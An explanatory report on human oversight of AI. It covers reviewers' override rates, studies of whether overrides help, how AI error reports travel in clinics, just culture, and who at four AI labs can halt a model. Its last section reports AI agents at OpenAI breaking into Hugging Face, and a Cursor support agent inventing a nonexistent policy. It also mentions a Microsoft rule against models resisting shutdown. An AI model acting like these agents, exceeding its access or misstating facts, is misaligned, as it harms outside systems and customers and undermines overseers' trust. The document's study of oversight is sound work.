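The most recent figures are for AI agents that write software. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's requests to run a command or change a file. Most such requests are routine, so a careful user would approve most of them. But Anthropic also described users who had stopped paying close attention to what they approved, and it built an automatic check to make many of these decisions for them.

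In medicine, how often clinicians ignore AI warnings depends heavily on how the organization introduces the tool. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, published a study of nearly 40,000 patient visits. An AI system read the clinician's notes during the visit and, if it detected a serious problem, showed a red warning that the clinician could ignore. At the start, 35–40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved. After Penda coached its staff and gave them feedback on their performance, this fell to about 20% among clinicians who could see the warnings and stayed around 40% among those who could not. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, as judged by doctors who reviewed the records.

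Clinicians often discard AI-written text. Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *JAMA Network Open*, followed clinicians at Stanford whose software drafted replies to patients' messages. On average, clinicians used the drafts for 20% of messages. Ignoring a draft took no effort and needed no explanation, which may be why they used so few.

Spanish police use software called VioGén to estimate the risk that someone who reports domestic violence will suffer another attack. Officers accept its score about 95% of the time, officials told *The New York Times* in 2024. In Catalonia, a program called RisCanvi scores the risk of reoffending and informs decisions on parole. Prison staff departed from it in 3.2% of cases, *La Vanguardia* reported in 2021.

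The available insurance figures show how often insurers reverse denials after patients appeal. In 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care. Patients appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the appeals, HEALTH CARE un-covered reports. Insurers therefore reversed roughly one denial in ten. The much-repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" comes from the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, and it also covers only denials that patients challenged. According to the complaint, about 0.2% of patients appealed. People probably appeal when their case is strong, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower, but nobody can calculate it from appeals alone.

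Doctors have been overriding simple drug warnings in hospital software for decades. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of these warnings. Many were irrelevant to the patient, so doctors had good reason to dismiss them, but the habit made it easier to dismiss an important one.

None of these rates shows whether the reviewers were doing their job. An officer who accepts 95% of scores may be checking an accurate system or not checking at all. An organization can find out by adding known errors to the work and counting how many the reviewers catch.

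### An experiment with planted errors

Emma Wiles, who researches AI and work at Boston University, and colleagues from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) studied whether managers check an AI system's work less carefully when their company calls it an employee. They recruited 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance in the United States, Canada and the European Union, and obtained 813 usable responses, according to Krass in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*. Of those surveyed, 31% said their organization already described AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said it listed AI agents on its organization chart.

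Each participant had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing errors. Everyone got the same documents, but the researchers told one group that an AI tool had produced them, another that an AI employee named ALEX-3 had, and the rest that a human employee named Alex had. Participants then decided, among other things, whether to ask for a further review and who would be responsible if an error got through.

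Across the full sample, the label made no statistically significant difference. The fall in error-catching came from managers whose companies already list AI agents on the organization chart. Within that group, those who believed ALEX-3 had written the documents caught about 16% fewer errors than those who believed an AI tool had, according to HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. They were also more likely to ask someone else to check the work, which Wiles described as "just kind of kicking it down the road".

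Most summaries leave out the restriction to this group. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* states that managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI had the employee label, and assigned 9 percentage points less responsibility to individuals and 8 points more to the AI. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, also describes the drop as if it applied to managers in general. The researchers themselves, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, make a softer claim in *Harvard Business Review*, that treating AI as an employee "can" reduce the quality of review. They also found that the label did not make people meaningfully more willing to adopt AI, although companies use the label partly for that purpose.

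The researchers assigned the labels at random, so the comparison between ALEX-3 and the AI tool is fair even within the smaller group. But companies chose whether to put AI on their charts, and those that did may already have had less careful managers, so the experiment cannot show that changing the chart would make managers careless. The group was also small. If it made up 23% of the usable responses, it had about 190 people, or some 60 for each label. A difference that appears in one small group but not in the whole sample may be partly due to chance, and another team should repeat the experiment before a company relies on the 16% figure.

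The difference was much larger for requests for a second opinion. In the comparison group, 98% of managers requested an additional review when it cost nothing, and 45% did so when the researchers told them it would be costly. A company that bills a department for each extra review, or delays its work, will get fewer reviews and miss some that it needed.

Krass also quotes a manager whose organization named its agent Kevin. When something goes wrong, the manager's colleagues ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" Wiles recommends giving every agent a human owner who is accountable for its work.

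### When an override improves the result

A reviewer who catches errors can still increase the total number of errors, because she also rejects outputs that were right. Suppose software decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 900 right. A reviewer catches 60 of the 100 errors but wrongly overrides 10% of the correct outputs, which is 90 cases. There are now 130 errors instead of 100.

In general, if the software is right with probability *a*, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors and wrongly rejects a share *f* of its correct outputs, her overrides reduce the number of errors only if

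*f* × *a* < *c* × (1 − *a*).

To help, the reviewer in the example must wrongly reject fewer than 6.7% of the correct outputs. If a better version of the software is right 98% of the time, the limit falls to about 1.2%. So a reviewer who was useful last year can become harmful after an upgrade, even if she works exactly as before. The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but a hospital may accept many unnecessary checks on patients for each sudden deterioration that a nurse catches.

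Field studies of earlier systems mostly found that reviewers' overrides made results worse. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), studied 15 companies that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. After the test was introduced, new employees stayed about 15% longer. The economists also counted how often managers made exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more exceptions hired employees who left sooner. If managers had mostly made exceptions because they had information the test missed, those employees should have stayed longer.

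Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran a field experiment with a car parts retailer (*Management Science*, 2020). Software recommended which parts to stock, and the retailer's merchants could override it. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They lowered it for older products with a long sales record but raised it for products in the growth stage, when past sales are a poor guide to future demand.

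The effect of overrides is harder to measure in court, because a defendant whom a judge detains has no chance to miss a hearing or commit a new offence. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang addressed this by studying a court that assigned cases to bail judges more or less at random. Some judges release far more people than others, so their cases help to show how defendants whom a stricter judge would have detained behave. The study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm in accuracy and fairness. They were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to a striking event in the case.

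These results suggest limiting overrides to people who are good at them or to cases where the software lacks information. An organization has to identify those people and cases by measurement, not by a judge's or manager's own confidence. It also needs a fair number of overrides from each person before it can distinguish skill from luck.

The evidence is mixed on whether overrides make treatment more equal. A 2011 reform in Kentucky recommended release without money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override this recommendation for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, however, staff who use an algorithm to screen reports of child neglect narrowed a racial gap. Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap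 between the investigation rates for reports about Black and white children, and that the workers' decisions reduced it to 9%.

The same county also provides some of the best evidence that reviewers can recognize a wrong output. A technical fault made the software show miscalculated scores for some calls. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records.

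### Results with newer AI

Language models have changed the comparison, since they can match or beat professionals on many tasks. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *JAMA Network Open*, gave 50 doctors difficult written cases to diagnose. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the second group. Access to the model helped the doctors little, perhaps partly because their prompts were less careful than the one the researchers used when they tested it alone.

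In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues tested the opposite failure, accepting wrong advice. They gave 44 doctors trained in using AI a language model's recommendations on six cases. For half of the doctors, three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73%, against 85% for those who saw only correct recommendations. All the doctors were free to reject the advice, and their training had covered how to evaluate it.

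*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Eli Ben-Michael, James Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a risk score in some bail cases and not in others. The score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Leaving the decisions to the score alone, or to the language model Llama 3, would have made them worse, mainly because both would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. This result favours human judgment, but it conflicts less than it seems to with the finding on bail judges by Angelova and her colleagues, because the Wisconsin trial used a different score and very few decision-makers, and some judges in the other study also beat the algorithm.

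Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 such experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually lowered the result when the AI was better. Apparently people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to overrule it.

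All these experiments used models that companies have since replaced with far more capable ones. If the pattern holds, overriding the software is less likely to improve decisions now than in 2023 on tasks where the software has overtaken the staff. It could still help where the reviewer knows something that nobody entered into the system. This is normal in many offices, where a caseworker has talked to the applicant and the software has only the form.

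### Ben Green's objection, and the replies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee algorithms in public decisions. Some forbid decisions without any human involvement, others insist that officials keep their discretion, and the more demanding ones ask for oversight to be "meaningful". Green argued that all of them depend on oversight that the evidence shows people cannot reliably provide.

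He then argued that these policies make things worse. Requiring human oversight makes a faulty or controversial system look safe enough to adopt, so an agency can introduce software that the public would otherwise have rejected. When the system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the output, even though that person had the least influence over the system.

Green proposed reversing the burden of proof. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

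Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, accepts the evidence but draws a different lesson from it. *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* argues that lawmakers should design oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or biased. Laux borrows safeguards from democratic institutions, such as limited terms, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons. This brings him closer to Green's position, which also puts the burden on the institution instead of the individual reviewer.

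*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, gives reasons to involve a person besides correcting errors. An official can explain a decision, treat an applicant with dignity, slow down a process that is moving too fast, or take responsibility. A welfare office might therefore keep a caseworker even if her overrides do not improve accuracy. The office should say which job she is there to do, because explaining decisions requires different training and powers from catching errors. This is an answer to Green's charge that oversight fails at its purpose, but less so to his charge that the human presence helps a bad system win approval.

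Gaube and her colleagues cite Green and agree that oversight may sometimes be humanly impossible. Their framework also defines oversight more broadly, to include a radiologist correcting one report, someone else checking results over weeks to see whether the software is getting worse, and a compliance officer who can demand that the developer retrain it. They judge the whole arrangement by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so an organization cannot show that its oversight works by producing a list of signatures. This test meets much of Green's demand for evidence.

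The test is strict, and current law mostly does not require it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses automation bias, but it does not expressly require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. The Polish employment offices would have passed a check on whether counsellors had the power to change a profile, but they would have failed a test of how many deliberately planted wrong profiles the counsellors corrected.

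## How error reports travel inside an organization that uses AI

Overriding a wrong output protects one person. If the software keeps making the same mistake, somebody has to tell a person who can change or stop the software, and many reports never reach such a person.

Suppose a clinic uses AI software to listen to each appointment and draft the doctor's note. After an update, the software starts listing medicines as current when patients say they have stopped taking them. It makes this error in the note of a patient who has stopped taking a blood thinner. If she later has a stroke, doctors who read the note may withhold a clot-dissolving drug, because these drugs are dangerous for people on blood thinners.

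### Noticing the error

The doctor who reads an AI draft has the first chance to notice an error in it. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors research centre at the hospital group MedStar Health, describes simulations in which doctors used AI drafts to answer patients' messages. When a draft contained an error, 75% of the doctors missed it.

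The patient might notice the error later if she reads her record. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) points out that patients and families are often the first to detect harm. But patients rarely see the AI that hospitals use, so their complaints may not mention it.

A doctor who notices an error in an AI-drafted note will probably delete the line, sign the note and call in the next patient. The note is now correct, but nobody else knows that the draft was wrong. Reporting the error takes longer than correcting it and mostly helps other doctors' patients. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a 2024 pilot in which 31 doctors used AI software for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them, or 4.7%. The pilot existed partly to collect these evaluations, so doctors in an ordinary clinic would probably report errors less often.

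The clinic can recover some of this information by comparing each draft with the signed note. The pilot used the vendor's figure for how much of the text doctors had changed. Such a figure doesn't distinguish a reworded sentence from a deleted blood thinner, so somebody also has to read a sample of the changes.

### Suspecting the software

A doctor who sees one wrong medicine may think the software misheard the patient. A colleague who sees a similar error may think the same, and neither has much reason to suspect the update. Nicoleta Economou, who leads AI oversight at Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, warned at the same event as Ratwani that AI can repeat an error across many patients and clinicians before anyone recognizes it. Ratwani added that staff may blame something other than the AI.

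One curious employee can uncover a failure that others have missed. Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority, a state agency that collects hospitals' safety reports, describes a nurse whose pager stopped receiving heart-monitor alarms one Sunday night. She sent test messages to the other nurses on her unit and found that none of their pagers worked. Pagers were down across the hospital, and no other unit had noticed. Engineers restored them within about two and a half hours of her first report.

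The doctor could run a similar test by asking colleagues to check the medicines in their last ten notes. But she would have to think of it, because a wrong note looks much like a right one and is harder to notice than a pager that receives no test message.

### Where the report goes

The doctor can tell her manager, fill in the clinic's incident form, call the IT desk, or click a feedback button that sends a message to the provider. The button is quickest, but if she uses only that, the clinic has no record of the error and cannot warn other doctors or correct old notes, even if the provider fixes the fault. The provider's help desk may also treat the message as one customer's problem and, like Fujitsu with Horizon, keep no central count of reported bugs.

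If an error report stays inside the clinic, the AI provider may never learn of the fault, and only the provider can check whether other clinics have it too. The clinic therefore needs to keep its own copy of the report and make someone responsible for sending it to the provider.

Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is adding a flag to its patient safety reports so that staff can mark when AI was involved. It has also opened an inbox for AI problems that do not affect safety. MedStar's reporting system has a similar option, which Ratwani called "a weak solution" because staff who do not realize that a problem involves AI will not use it. Joyce and colleagues suggest that hospitals also consider a simple "thumbs down" button whose results go to a central team. More people will click it than fill in a form, but the team will not learn from a click what was wrong.

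### What a good report contains

> *Illustration:* On Monday at 9:40, the visit-notes software (version 5.2) listed a blood thinner as a current medicine, although the patient had said she came off it in March. I deleted the entry before signing, and she came to no harm. I saved the draft and the recording. Two colleagues found the same error in last week's notes.

An engineer needs the input, the output and the software version to reproduce the error. The doctor has to save the draft immediately, because signing may overwrite it and the software may write something different next time. The version helps show whether the fault began with an update. The report also records the consequence, in this case a near miss, meaning that somebody caught the error before it did harm. Near misses are worth reporting because the next doctor may not catch the same error. The recording contains medical information,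 so it should not be emailed to the vendor. The report should say where it is stored instead.

*From model failure to system harm*, published in September 2026, proposes that error reports also state which patients the error affected, whether it recurred and, where possible, how often people used the software. Without usage figures, ten reports could mean ten errors in 100 notes or in 100,000. A doctor between appointments cannot supply all of this, so the software should fill in its version and the usage figures automatically.

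Error reports often lack basic facts. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about devices that use AI. All of them lacked the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 73% did not indicate whether the reporter was a health professional. For medical devices in general, the figures were 90%, 22% and 43%. Manufacturers sometimes asked users for more information but got no reply.

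### Sorting and grading

In a hospital, a patient safety manager typically assigns the report a category and a severity grade. The blood thinner report could go under "medication", under "documentation", or under "user error", since the doctor is responsible for whatever she signs. If the form allows only one cause, the record may not mention the software. Calling it user error also leads the clinic to remind doctors to read their drafts instead of getting the software fixed, so the software keeps making the mistake.

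Managers in *Nurse and Other Healthcare Managers' Experiences and Recommendations for Patient Incident Reporting* said that people often classify similar incidents inconsistently. Some wanted an immediate alarm for serious events. But if the alarm depends on how much harm an error has done, staff will review a near miss last, even if the same fault is in hundreds of notes. The clinic would do better to grade a report by the worst harm the fault could plausibly cause and the number of outputs it might affect.

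Staff can also blame a device too readily. Babic and colleagues found only two reports classified as deaths, both about the same blood glucose monitor, and neither gave any indication that the device had caused the death. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) says the FDA had received eight unconfirmed reports of malfunctions or injury involving a navigation system for sinus surgery in the roughly three years before the maker added AI, and has received at least 100 since. The company that now owns the device responded that the reports show only that a system was in use when something went wrong. Nobody can tell from the counts whether AI made the device more dangerous without knowing how many operations surgeons performed with it. A report form should therefore have separate questions for whether AI was in use and whether anyone has established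 that it contributed to the problem.

### Reaching someone who can act, and hearing back

The safety manager may understand the patient's treatment but not the software, while the IT department may understand the software but not the treatment. If neither has the authority to stop the tool, the report has to wait for a committee. To avoid this, Joyce and colleagues recommend that a hospital keep a searchable list of all its clinical AI tools, with an accountable person for each, and plan in advance how to pause a tool in an emergency. They also advise keeping the team that introduces a tool separate from the team that oversees it, because people who championed the software have a reason to explain away its errors.

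At the imaginary clinic, the medical director could switch off the medicine list and keep the rest of the draft. She would then need to find every note the software had drafted since the update, which she could do only if the clinic's records showed which notes those were.

The doctor who reported the error needs to hear what happened, even if the software was right and she was wrong. If she hears nothing, she may reasonably conclude that reporting is a waste of time. Her colleagues need to know about any fault too, because they have to check the medicines themselves until the provider fixes it.

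### How much hospital reporting misses

Hospitals were already missing most of their errors before they had AI. For HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), the inspector general of the US health department started from a sample of 770 patients in Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people, who had left hospital in October 2018. Earlier inspectors had found 299 harm events among them. Hospitals answered questions about 266 of these events, and Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the results:

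| Stage | Events |
|---|---|
| Harm events that hospitals answered questions about | 266 |
| Definitely recorded in a hospital's incident or monitoring system | 94 |
| Recorded, with enough information to tell whether the hospital investigated | 48 |
| Investigated | 17 |
| Led to improvements | 11 |

The hospitals had not recorded 49% of the patient harm events, and it was unclear whether they had recorded another 16%. Staff had not considered 46% of the unrecorded events to be harm. An earlier review, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, estimated that hospitals captured only 14% of events. It counted only events captured by incident reporting systems, while the newer review also counted those captured by other kinds of monitoring, so the two figures do not show how much hospitals have improved.

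Pennsylvania requires hospitals to report both harm and near misses, and Kepner and Jones (2026), in *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025*, analysed 326,672 reports from that year. In a preliminary search of the same state database, the Patient Safety Authority's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025) found very few reports that described AI as a cause. Most of the AI-related reports it sampled were about software that had caught or tried to prevent a problem, such as a finding that a doctor had missed on a scan. In one of the exceptions, a new monitoring program sent staff so many notifications that they were slow to find an urgent one. The agency thinks the true number could be higher, because reporters may not know that a device uses AI, and may discover only much later that its advice was wrong.

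The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a large public hospital system, and its patient safety reporting system receives about 180,000 reports a year. Inspectors who searched the reporting system for any mention of AI found none, according to the VA inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). Staff use two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, to draft notes and summarize patients' care. Of 135 prompts that staff had shared in an internal app, 79 were clinical.

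The tools may have made errors that were never recorded as AI errors, because the reporting form had no category for AI. VA's patient safety centre asked for one in 2025, but the military health agency that shares the reporting system had made no formal decision. A safety manager might classify an incident by what happened to the patient and never mention the chat tool. VA also had no way to identify notes that the tools had drafted, so it could not check them for errors afterwards.

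VA classed its AI scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes, as "high-impact", which means it needs testing, monitoring and human oversight. VA's leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and left them out of this class, although clinicians used them for much the same work. After VA OIG issued a preliminary warning in January, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), VA's safety centre planned to add an AI category to the reporting system and teach staff to recognize AI errors. VA aims to act on the final report's recommendations by April 2027.

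People do remember errors when asked directly. ECRI, an American patient safety nonprofit, surveyed 124 people responsible for quality, safety, risk and compliance. Nearly a third had encountered an AI output in the past year that they thought was wrong or misleading, and 9% reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected care, according to AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care*. The survey is small, but it suggests that the search at VA came up empty because errors weren't reported. ECRI has since started collecting such cases from hospitals across the country.

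*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* (2025) is the main American guidance on the subject. It was published by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, which develops standards for AI in medicine. They advise hospitals to record AI errors and near misses in their existing safety systems, set up a process for telling leaders and vendors about them, and put somebody in charge of AI safety. They also want hospitals to send reports that don't identify the hospital or the patient to an independent organization that can look for patterns across many hospitals.

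This sharing is voluntary, because the two organizations worry that new regulation would hold back innovation. The federal inspectors' sample gives some idea of how well voluntary reporting works. Hospitals had to report 15 of the 94 recorded events to outside authorities, and reported five. They voluntarily reported seven of the other 79 to outside groups. Most events in both groups went unreported, though the numbers are tiny and the events that had to be reported were probably more serious.

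### Aviation and "just culture"

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly. Some weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

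The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. NASA runs it, so pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that can punish them. NASA removes names before publishing reports. The FAA also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident or the pilot has another recent violation. The FAA can still put the violation on the pilot's record if it learns of it from another source.

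The psychologist James Reason used the term "just culture" for one in which an organization does not punish honest mistakes but does punish recklessness. A doctor who overlooks one wrong line in a long AI-drafted note has made an honest mistake, while one who has plenty of time to check but signs every draft unread is reckless. A common test is whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same in that situation. If every doctor at a clinic signs drafts unread because they have three minutes per patient, punishing one of them will not make the notes safer.

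Some evidence suggests that protecting people who report errors increases reporting. Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports a year before a 2001 law made their reports confidential and exempt from punishment, and more than 900 in the first year afterwards, according to Peter Nørbjerg of the Danish air traffic service. But the law also made it an offence not to report, so the increase cannot be attributed to these protections alone. In a 1996 study of hospital units, Amy Edmondson of Harvard found that those with better leadership and relationships recorded more medication errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report them.

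Protection for staff who report errors may do less where it exists mainly in a policy. Marc Edwards surveyed American hospitals for a 2018 study and found that most had adopted just culture, but saw little evidence that it had improved their results. Healthcare Innovation's *AI for Diagnostics Tops ECRI's Patient Safety Challenge List* reports that ECRI now recommends a just culture so that staff will speak up about AI. The advice is reasonable, but nobody has yet shown that a just culture increases reports of AI errors in particular.

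Critics object that protecting people who report errors also protects people who should answer for what they did. In 2007, Southwest Airlines used an FAA program that spares companies penalties for violations they disclose to report that it had missed crack inspections on 46 aircraft. It kept flying the planes for several more days, and an FAA supervisor let it. The agency proposed a $10.2 million fine only after two of its inspectors took the matter to Congress. Another difficulty, raised by the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, is that somebody has to decide which conduct is too reckless to protect. At a clinic, that may be the manager who limited appointments to three minutes and so may have contributed to the error.

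An organization can promise not to punish people who report errors without excusing itself from responsibility. A clinic, for example, can protect a doctor who reports an incorrect note and still tell the patient, correct her record and compensate her for any harm. It can also have someone other than the doctor's manager decide whether the doctor was reckless.

### What standards and EU law require

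ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, has controls that call for a process for staff to raise concerns, a way for outsiders to report harm, and a plan for telling users about incidents. The accompanying guidance recommends confidential or anonymous reporting, protection against reprisals, and timely escalation to management. A company can be certified without adopting every control if it justifies each omission. The standard sets no general deadline for a report to reach someone with the authority to stop the AI system.

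The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary and does not lead to certification. It recommends that organizations let users and affected communities report problems and appeal outcomes, include this feedback in their evaluations, and tell the relevant people about errors. It also recommends that they assign responsibility for switching off a system that does not work as intended, so that reports reach someone who can act on them.

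Article 26(5) of the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them according to the provider's instructions and, where relevant, send the provider information about how they perform. When deployers suspend a system because it is dangerous, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. If they identify a serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, they must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Providers have their own reporting duties.

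Like the Act's other rules for high-risk systems, these duties do not apply yet. When they do, they may not cover the imaginary clinic, because note-taking software is not necessarily high-risk. They also depend on what the deployer knows, so if doctors correct the notes without reporting the errors, the clinic's managers may never have a reason to think the system is dangerous.

### Measures an organization can compute

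The most useful measure may be how long an error continued before somebody with the authority to stop the software knew about it. Suppose the clinic installs the update on 1 June, a doctor first corrects a wrong medicine on 2 June, someone files a report on 15 June, and the medical director reads it on 29 June. The delay is 28 days, including 13 between the first correction and the report and 14 before the director read it. If the software made the mistake in eight notes a day, it affected 224 notes before she knew. The clinic needs an easier form to shorten the first wait and faster sorting to shorten the second.

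An organization can also compute the share of confirmed errors that customers or other affected people found first. In April 2025, an AI support agent for the coding tool Cursor told users that a policy barred them from logging in on several devices. No such policy existed, and users complained publicly and cancelled subscriptions before the company corrected the mistake. A high share means the organization's own checks are failing. A low share is reassuring only if affected people can recognize errors and report them easily.

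The number of reports alone is a poor measure, since it rises both when the software gets worse and when staff become more willing to report. To estimate how many errors nobody found, the clinic can have an auditor independently check a set of notes that doctors have already reviewed. Suppose the doctors reported 30 errors and the auditor found 40, including 12 that the doctors had reported. The doctors then caught 30% of the auditor's errors. If they caught the same share of all errors, their 30 reports are 30% of a total of 100. Together, the doctors and the auditor found 58 different errors, so about 42 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both are likely to find the most obvious errors.

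## Who can halt a model at an AI company, and who is told when it misbehaves

Only the provider of an AI system can halt it for every customer, and usually only the provider can see what a model does before customers get it. Several of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 happened at that stage, during training and testing.

### Who decides at four companies

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft each publish a framework that describes which dangerous abilities they test for, what safeguards those abilities require, and who judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

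| Company and framework | Who decides | Who advises | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal safety teams and outside reviewers | The board |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | The chief executive or a delegate | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders | The board, through its Safety and Security Committee |
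| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | An internal governance body | Safety and research teams | Not specified |
| Microsoft, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Executive officers or their delegates | The teams that test the model | Not specified |

At Anthropic, Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can appoint a majority of the board. Until February 2026, the Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The policy's third version replaced this with a narrower promise that depends partly on whether Anthropic is ahead of its competitors. Anthropic argued that a careful company that stops alone may leave AI development to less careful ones.

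OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025, the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the company's own rules would allow it. But the committee learns about a model mostly from the managers it oversees, so those managers probably keep much of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, meaning effective control over decisions. The board's formal authority proved limited in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

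In the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind promised not to put a model with certain dangerous abilities on general release until a governance body had accepted the case that it was safe. An earlier version listed three internal councils that might make that decision, but Google DeepMind named no person in either version.

Microsoft has promised to pause development if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. In September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct requiring its models never to resist shutdown. The code governs how the models behave, but someone at Microsoft still has to decide when to shut one down.

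### When companies have used the power

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first large stage of building a model. Amodei said that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues. This is good evidence that Amodei can stop a training run, but not that anyone else at Anthropic can stop one he wants.

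After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI ended all training and use of the internal research model that had done most of the damage, along with models derived from it, on 25 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company paused part of the training of models intended for release, and that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold in late August. OpenAI also delayed the release of its next model, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI (2026) said the Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review of the incident, but has not said that the committee ordered any of these pauses.

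### The Rosenbacke test

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for what companies publish about such powers. Under it, every developer would state publicly who inside the company can say no, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An answer must contain four things to pass.

A company's account of who can halt its models must name a person, not just a committee or job title, who has the authority to decide and whom others can later ask for reasons. It must give the date the arrangement took or will take effect, and include a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. The company must also have used its power to halt a model, tested that power under independent observation, or admitted that it has done neither.

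None of the four companies passes on a strict reading of its framework and its public statements, though Anthropic comes closest.

| Company | Named person | Date | Number | Stop used or tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, Amodei and Kaplan | Yes | No count of challenged or changed decisions | Used in November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Yes for releases; unclear for a test that goes wrong | Yes for the framework | A 30-minute limit for responding to severe alerts, but no count of decisions | Used in July 2026, after the break-in |
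| Google DeepMind | No | Yes | No count | No published case |
| Microsoft | No | Yes | No count | No published case |

Passing the test would still leave much unknown. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against treating the number of stops as a score, because frequent stops can mean either vigilant supervision or careless work beforehand. They also warn that a named person with too much to lose may choose whatever is easiest to defend. The test concerns people and institutions, so it assumes that the model can be monitored and shut down. It also cannot show whether a company would stop while its competitors carried on, which is when stopping would hurt it most.

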